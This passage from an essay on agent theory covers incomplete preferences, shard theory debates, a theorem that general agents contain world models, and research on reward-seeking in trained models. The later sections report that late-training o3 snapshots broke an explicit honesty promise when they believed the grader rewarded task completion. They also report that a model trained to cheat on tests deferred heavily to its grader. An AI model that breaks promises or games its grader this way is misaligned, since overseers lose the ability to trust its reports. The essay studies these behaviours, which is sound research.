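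Thornley replied that the veto causes the trouble, not the missing preferences. An agent that knew it would later be offered pepperoni would accept the anchovy. Wentworth answered that real agents can plan ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered, and that small, fully known sequences of offers are a poor model of the world. But an agent can use probabilities to account for offers it can't predict. In the pizza example, it would treat the first trade as an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. Both members would prefer that chance to mushroom, so the agent would make the trade without any contract, provided that it then accepted the pepperoni if offered. It would still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni if asked to choose between them, whereas the committee bound by the contract would always take the pepperoni.

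An agent that can't foresee future trades at all will get pepperoni less often than it could, but it won't know this, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the pressure to change could come from outside the agent, from a designer, evolution or a training algorithm that favours agents with better results. Thornley accepts this but points out that it is a different argument from the usual one, in which the agent makes itself consistent through its own reasoning.

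Even a designer gains from completing a short-sighted agent's preferences only if some offers are more common than others. Suppose that half the time choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and half the time choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so there is no point in making it prefer one to the other. If the proportions are 60% and 40%, always choosing B reduces the chance to 40%. Giving the agent foresight could reduce it to zero.

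*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents a related disagreement between Wentworth and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wentworth says that competition stops systems with valuable resources from letting others drain those resources, but gives the systems no similar reason to avoid history-dependent preferences. Soares says the obvious reason to avoid them is that systems with such preferences pass up free gains, and he expects very powerful AI systems not to do this. Petersen's theorem counts against Soares because it describes an agent that has incomplete preferences but misses no gain it could have foreseen.

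A far-sighted agent therefore does not have to complete its preferences to avoid exploitation. But Thornley concedes that it may have no reason to keep them incomplete either. Someone who prefers x to y has a reason to refuse a pill that would reverse this preference, because she would then choose y. If she has no preference between them, a pill that makes her prefer x gives her no such reason, since she is already fine with choosing x. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal. He mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Williamson that filling one gap in an agent's preferences can change its other choices in ways it would now dislike, but a short version of the argument had not convinced him. If Thornley is right about the pill, gaps could disappear as a side effect of further training or of another change the agent makes to itself.

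### Working out what one's values are for

An agent could also become more consistent by examining itself. To do this, it needs some model of its own values, and Turner argues in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) that learning to predict would supply one. For example, if someone wants pretzels only when she is near them, and her world model leaves this out, she will wrongly expect to walk past a bag of pretzels without eating any.

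The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis thinks that an agent with such a model will eventually stop being guided by its contextual values. Value-child can notice that something in him favours hard work in certain situations. He can imagine other situations, see how it responds, conclude that its purpose is to make him work hard, and store "working hard" in his world model as one of his values. Turner had called "maximise my candy value" a type error, because a contextual value outputs actions, not a number. Ruthenis replies that the boy's reasoning converts the value into a quantity in his world model, namely how hard he is working. A planner can try to maximise that quantity in any situation, even when the original value is inactive.

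In Ruthenis's account, people already do some of this. Someone who feels too sick to eat may still order a cake for next week's party because she knows she will want it then. Her decision relies on a model of a want that is currently inactive. Ruthenis expects mature agents to plan this way more and more, and then to combine all the values they have inferred into one utility function. No human has finished the process, but he thinks a superintelligence would find it easy. On this view, shard theory describes only a stage between simple heuristics and a mind devoted to a single fixed goal. He predicts that agents will develop this way because it helps them cope with unfamiliar situations.

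Charles Foster replied that this account leaves out whatever makes the decisions. The boy adopts "working hard" as a conscious goal, and keeps it in mind, only because circuits formed by his earlier learning favour doing so. Foster makes the same point with a fear of spiders. A person might habitually check whether her plans involve spiders, but if she had no aversion to them, she would notice that a plan involved spiders and carry on with it.

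He also asked why the boy would conclude that he should work as hard as possible. The boy observes something like "at school I feel drawn to keep quiet, and I think about how hard I'm working", which is compatible with wanting to work just hard enough, or to work hard only at school. Ruthenis admitted that he was not entirely sure what mechanism would produce the conclusion. This gap is significant because a maximiser can behave very differently from an agent that is content with enough.

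Ruthenis and Foster traced much of their disagreement to how planning works. Ruthenis believes a capable mind contains a general-purpose search procedure, separate from its values, which can accept any goal. Foster believes planning is what happens when the same circuits run repeatedly, each step providing the input for the next, so there is no separate planner that could override the values. The Sokoban network fits Foster's picture fairly well, since its tendency to continue in a straight line is part of how it searches. But it solves only one kind of puzzle, and Ruthenis's prediction is about agents that pursue many goals and can describe their own values.

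They also disagreed about how people behave. Ruthenis imagined a kind person who separately values not killing, friendship and cheering people up, then combines these values into utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and does something terrible for the greater good. Foster thought this was very rare even among philosophers, who mostly adopt the theory as "attire" and keep making decisions as before. Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their conclusions seriously, but a superintelligence would. Foster added that compiling a utility function can be a poor way to serve one's values. For example, a man who values time with his family would not spend several years ranking every possible state of the world before going home to them.

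Foster's first reply is right about who makes the decision, but it does not refute Ruthenis's prediction. A parliament can vote to hand its powers to a president. An agent's contextual values could similarly lead it to favour a change that leaves those values with little influence. The important question is whether the agent would foresee this, and what those values would lead it to require in return.

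### Where the reflecting happens

Soares argued that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its inner conflicts. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb that would kill as many. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people even when they are far away, or to care no more about the people in front of him than about distant ones. The strongest value does not always prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet give up the mockery on reflection. Soares therefore saw no reason to expect an AI system that began with a value for diamonds, among many others, to end up making diamonds. He also doubted that Turner's training method would produce a capable agent at all.

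Suppose the pupil who chose between studying, playing and a mix of the two decides to fix one set of priorities for life, and chooses them using the weights active at the time. The priorities she fixes can then depend heavily on her circumstances when she chooses.

| Where she decides | Weight on learning | Weight on play | Plan she fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In class | 0.8 | 0.3 | Always study |
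| Among friends | 0.3 | 0.9 | Always play |
| With both values equally active | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always mix |

Each plan would make her perfectly consistent and would maximise a utility function. But under the first two, one of her values gets nothing, whereas before the change both got something.

Turner replied to Soares that an agent would not give up a strong value in this way. An agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds a plan will lead to will judge the adoption of a new utility function by the same standard, and will reject the function if it predicts that no diamonds would result. A weak value that conflicts directly with several powerful ones, such as the enjoyment of mockery, might well disappear. But values for diamonds and for staples compete only for materials and energy, and Turner expected the agent to strike a bargain between them, for instance by using one comet for diamonds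 and another for staples.

This reply depends on the value being active when the agent reflects. The pupil's value for play would have been a reason to reject a lifetime of study, but it had little influence in the classroom. One commenter gave the similar example of a person who wants ice cream whenever he sees it but, on reflection, regards this as a quirk to plan around and not as something worthwhile in itself. The commenter feared that the safety-related values people instil in an AI system would be quirks of this kind, while values closely tied to planning, such as a drive for power, would come to determine its behaviour. Another suggested that trainers could treat reflection as one more situation to train on and reward the agent for reaching the right conclusions. This might work, but the trainers would have to judge whether the agent really held the conclusions it expressed.

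The reply also requires an accurate forecast. An agent's values can lead it to reject a successor only if it predicts that the successor will act against them, and a new utility function may have consequences that its designer did not foresee. Turner thinks an AI system would be better placed than a person to handle this. In his story, the AI can read its own code, test changes on a copy of itself, and restore an earlier version if it finds that its values have drifted. Foster noted that an AI could also run exact copies of itself instead of designing a successor from scratch.

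### Turner's concession

In Turner's diamond story, an AI system's contextual values eventually become a single utility function through what he calls a "values handshake", a bargain among the values active at the time. Before the bargain, the system sometimes stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Both values would be better served if it collected the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The system removes such conflicts one after another until it has one utility function that is active in every situation. It is then reflectively stable, meaning that when it examines its values and its way of deciding, it chooses to keep them.

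A reader asked Turner whether agents with contextual values would eventually become expected utility maximisers, and he answered that he expected a wide range of them to do so. He gave the example of an agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds. It daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with fewer of both than it could have had. Given time and the ability to change itself, it will adopt a way of deciding that avoids this.

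Turner considered this a mild concession because the agent would construct its utility function to serve its own values. It would reject any function that it could see led to absurd results, such as a universe filled with tiny objects that technically count as dogs. It also would not bother to make its choices consistent in strange situations it never expects to face. Turner's position thus differs from the standard picture mainly in how the agent might become a utility maximiser and which utility functions it is likely to adopt.

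The reader still worried that the agent might mistakenly choose a bad utility function, or choose one that suits it but harms people. The reader also worried that competition might push the agent into becoming a maximiser before it was ready. Turner's argument mainly addresses the first worry, because an agent has a reason to avoid what it would consider mistakes. The argument gives no reason to expect the agent to protect people whose interests its values left out from the start.

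The concession also limits the claim of stability. If Turner is right, an agent that cares without a utility function may acquire one once it can revise itself freely. He expects the original values to have a lasting influence by shaping the function that replaces them. There is little evidence either way, since nobody has observed an agent use the power to rewrite its own values.

### Consistency without searching every plan

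An agent can become consistent without searching over every plan. The pupil who always chooses the mix maximises a utility function with equal weights on learning and play, but she has compared only three plans. Consistency requires her choices among the options she considers to fit together, but it does not determine how many options she considers or where they come from.

Gustafsson's account of completeness supports this separation. It requires only that a person have a way to rank any two options if she comes to compare them. She doesn't need to have ranked every pair in advance, which no human could do, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum to add any two numbers. An agent could therefore satisfy every condition for having a utility function without ever considering most plans.

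The reader who questioned Turner thought the agent would adopt an explicit calculation of expected utility anyway. The reader argued that this would guarantee that the agent's values never interfered with one another, even in situations it had not foreseen, and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. This gives the agent a reason to score plans by a common standard, but not to score every plan.

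Turner raised a further objection through an imagined Soares. Getting smarter seems to involve considering more options, so a self-improving agent might bring back the optimizer's curse however carefully it began. Turner answered that an agent that cares about diamonds would refuse to widen its search if it could predict this result, just as it would refuse to listen to a persuader it expected to fool it.

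An agent can still search widely where it trusts its evaluations, and a more capable agent will probably trust them in more areas. It might compare billions of crystal structures, whose properties it can calculate reliably, but refuse to examine more than a few plans that involve listening to a gifted persuader.

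## Can situation-triggered values handle unfamiliar and difficult problems?

A value that affects decisions only in certain situations may have no effect in a new one. Thane Ruthenis raised this objection by imagining value-child, the boy who wants to work hard, on a tropical island. A pandemic has closed his school, and he now lives with a grandmother who never disciplines him and keeps baking him cakes. His friends can no longer distract him with talk of video games, but he has also lost the classrooms and teachers that used to make him concentrate. He can hear the sea outside, and he can put off his recorded lessons indefinitely.

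Ruthenis argues that if the boy had only the responses school had taught him, he would get little done until new rewards slowly adjusted them. But from the first day, a child can decide to work hard, use his world model to predict what will distract him, and make rules for avoiding it. To do this, he has to know that working hard is one of his goals, not just have habits that used to result in hard work.

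Ruthenis also describes someone who is afraid of spiders and agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. He has never done anything like this and doesn't imagine the night in detail, so he never thinks of spiders and his fear doesn't put him off. He discovers the problem when he wakes up with a spider on his nose. If he had explicitly required his plans to avoid spiders, he would have asked whether the house was likely to contain any, and the answer would obviously have been yes.

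### How much an explicit goal concedes

Charles Foster answered that a learned value responds to concepts as well as to sights and places. A person who fears spiders can recoil whether she sees, remembers or imagines one. Similarly, the idea of robbing a jeweller's brings diamonds to mind, so it can activate a value for diamonds in someone who has never robbed anyone. If the idea then seems better than expected, Foster suggests, the brain immediately strengthens the thoughts that led to it, even without an external reward. On the island, an email from a maths teacher could activate value-child's wish to work hard, which could make his planner adopt that as a goal.

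On this reply, much of what Ruthenis says about competence is correct. In unfamiliar surroundings the boy relies on an abstract idea of hard work, an explicit goal and a general-purpose planner, and an agent with only reflexes would fail. But the theory of contextual values already allowed for such goals, since one of Turner's rules for candy gives the planner a subgoal. An agent can also have an explicit goal without maximising anything. The boy can plan to finish three lessons before lunch and then go swimming, without asking whether a fourth lesson would be better.

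The remaining weakness is that something has to bring the goal to mind. Foster agrees that a fear of spiders can't affect a plan if the person making it never thinks of spiders. Turner similarly warned in a footnote that an AI system that has learned to act on a value in one context won't necessarily act on it in another where its designers want it to. An agent would reduce this risk if it habitually stopped in any unfamiliar situation to ask which of its aims the situation affects, because novelty itself would then prompt it to consider them. An agent with one permanently active goal wouldn't need this habit, but it could also fail to foresee the spiders.

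### Learning to think and learning to want diamonds

Nate Soares doubted that training could produce both the intended values and intelligence. Turner's plan for an AI system that values diamonds was to start with a network trained by prediction and imitation, then reward it for reaching diamonds in a long series of tasks. Soares expected this to produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, because it would never need to think. If the trainers set tasks that do require thought, their rewards would strengthen many internal goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

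Turner replied that his tasks did require thought. They ranged from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving increasingly hard mazes in the real world, with a diamond at the end of each. He also suggested how the network could surpass the people it imitated. Human experts are often good at noticing which facts about a case matter but bad at weighing them, so a simple formula can outperform them using the same facts. Reinforcement learning might likewise find better ways to combine the skills the network learned by imitation.

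Turner agreed that the system would acquire other values too. One commenter doubted that this mattered, and asked whether people would stop having children as they became smarter just because they had also acquired curiosity. Another answered that people with more education and income do tend to have fewer children, and that contraception and pets let them satisfy related desires without having children. This supports part of Soares's worry, since a value can survive alongside the others that come with intelligence and still lose much of its influence when circumstances change.

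However, rewarding a network for understanding the world doesn't necessarily make it want understanding for its own sake. Skill at planning would earn reward in both chess and mazes, and the network could then use that skill to pursue diamonds or anything else it valued. Soares's argument doesn't establish how much of what a network learns from hard tasks would be skills like planning and how much would be new goals.

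### What a versatile agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this skill precise by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each result of each action never changes. The agent sees the current state in full, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and switching on the dishwasher immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n,

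P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any policy could reach,

where δ is its failure rate. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

The proof shows how to extract the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure without touching the button. She gives a perfect agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most r times, or step right and then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than r times. The agent's first step shows which outcome it considers more likely.

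If r is 6, stepping left has a 35% chance of success and stepping right a 65% chance, so the agent steps right. If r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it steps left. The observer can infer from this switch that the median number of openings in ten presses is seven, so the probability of an opening on each press is about 0.7. By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, she can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's policy.

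An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.022 at depth 1,001. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.029 even if the agent succeeds only half as often as possible. The depth of the goals an agent can handle therefore matters more here than its reliability. The researchers also tried a version of the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still small and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

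*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything. If the agent randomises, the proof needs δ to be below a half, because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. If the agent doesn't randomise, the paper shows that much simpler questions are enough. A perfect agent would rather try for three openings in a row (34%) than for one failure to open (30%), but would rather try for one failure than for four openings in a row (24%). These two choices place the probability of an opening between about 0.68 and 0.72.

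### A world model without a fixed goal

The theorem concerns an agent's knowledge rather than its desires. The observer supplies the goals, and the same knowledge would help the agent to open the door or keep it shut. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, and don't rely on the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. They also point out that the theorem proves that a policy contains a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

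A defender of maximising could rightly reply that a competent agent, by definition, comes close to maximising expected utility for each goal it receives, if we assign utility 1 to achieving the goal and 0 to failing. But this means only that the agent behaves approximately as if it were maximising a utility function, and that function changes whenever the observer changes the goal. An agent whose contextual values gave its planner one goal in class and another among friends could meet the definition just as well.

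The theorem does count against an agent made only of reflexes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without containing any information about how likely each action is to lead to each state. It only needs to know which action is best for each goal. But any set of rules good enough to handle a wide range of goals that take many steps must contain a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to. This fits shard theory, in which values act through a world model.

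But the theorem only partly covers value-child's problem on the island. It deals with new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas he has an old goal in a new environment. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what, and they argue that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. The boy therefore needs to know why he used to concentrate at school.

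### What solving a new problem would show

An agent can know a lot about the world and still not know which plans to consider, and a hard problem can have far too many to check. Suppose a language model finds a proof 1,000 tokens long that answers an open question in mathematics. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different texts of that length. The model must have examined only a minute fraction of them, and its training must have given it a good sense of which ones to try. This would be strong evidence that a trained network can solve a hard and unfamiliar problem without searching all plans. The Sokoban network already does this on a small scale, solving new puzzles while extending only a few routes at a time.

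The proof would reveal much less about the process inside the network. The model might have scored thousands of partial arguments and kept the best, as an explicit maximiser with a limited search would. It might have followed many learned habits of mathematical reasoning, or done some of both. A mathematical question also comes with a clear goal, so success wouldn't show what the model would pursue if nobody had set the question. It also wouldn't show whether the model was trying to find the truth or to satisfy whoever checked the answer.

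### Honest when the grader rewards honesty

The last possibility matters because reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying a grader on many tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the o3 experiment, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

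The invented documents that changed these beliefs could not describe the grader alone, because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers saw something like this in a pilot study. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. In the main experiment, the documents therefore always set two authorities against each other. If R is how often a model shows some behaviour, the measure is

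gap = logit R(grader wants it, the other authority doesn't) − logit R(the other authority wants it, the grader doesn't),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). The logit allows fair comparisons between common and rare behaviours, because a behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time can't become much more frequent. To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of an open model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

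In one test, a model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that values honesty, while the other reversed these roles. The table shows how often two snapshots of o3 broke the promise and the gap calculated from these rates.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
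|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot much more honest than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. This effect might change the exact rates, but it can't easily explain the large difference between the two versions of the late snapshot.

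Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary open model with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Reversing the beliefs shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating copy.

### Why variety might favour a single strategy

Shard theory leads us to expect that varied training will produce many values, each tied to the situations in which it earned reward. A standard calculation in reinforcement learning suggests that it could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model uses a certain strategy with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training can adjust. The strategy earns an average reward of R₁, and the alternative earns R₀. The expected reward is J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, and its slope is

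dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

Training changes θ in proportion to this slope, so a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the alternative. Suppose training consists of a million attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them gets 100,000 attempts in which training can strengthen it, but if there are 10,000 kinds, it gets only 100. A strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader wants and then doing it, gets a million attempts in both cases.

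In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a framework that Apollo Research calls Trait Selection Decomposition. It implies that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests the same. In that model, the variety of training needed for reward-seeking to dominate follows a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at first.

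If the prediction is right, a model trained on thousands of kinds of task could end up with one broad motive instead of the many narrow ones shard theorists expect. The o3 results fit this, since the model's deference to its grader grew across 14 different coding tests. But they come from one training run and don't show that the variety of tasks caused the increase. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of a model for the same length of time, some on more varied tasks than others.

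### Possible replies

A strategy can be general without being about reward. One reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments. Planning and careful checking are too, so varied training may mainly strengthen the skills that a contextual value needs in unfamiliar situations. Training could also favour broad motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. However, these alternatives do little to support the view that training will produce many narrow values, because they are broad too.

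The outcome may also depend on which tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, and the formula for the slope shows it too. If two strategies have the same advantage in reward, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for one that the model uses half the time and about 0.01 for one that it uses 1% of the time, so training strengthens the first about 25 times as fast. A model that starts with a strong habit of doing what users ask might therefore keep it, as long as the habit gets nearly as much reward as thinking about the grader. Different starting tendencies might help explain why vigji didn't find the o3 effect in Olmo 3, but so might differences in the amount and kind of training.

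Trainers could also try to ensure that the motives that spread to new situations are good ones. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an earlier OpenAI study by rewarding an open model for traits such as truthfulness. After 100 rounds of training, each with 512 attempts, the model showed the traits more often in areas that the training had not covered, and resisted prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a desirable trait beyond the training tasks, but a model that had learned that graders reward truthfulness would also do better on such tests. To rule this out, someone would have to test the model after reversing its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

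Finally, reward-seeking may itself depend on the situation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might try to please users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. By the working definition of caring, such a model cares to some degree about what its grader wants, and this could be due to a contextual value that becomes active when there are signs of grading.

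Such a value would be far broader than a liking for candy, but it would face the same difficulty in unfamiliar situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval a reward-seeker pursues is undefined when no grader is present. A model that had worked hard only for its grader would be in much the same position as value-child on his island, unless it imagined a grader and tried to please it.
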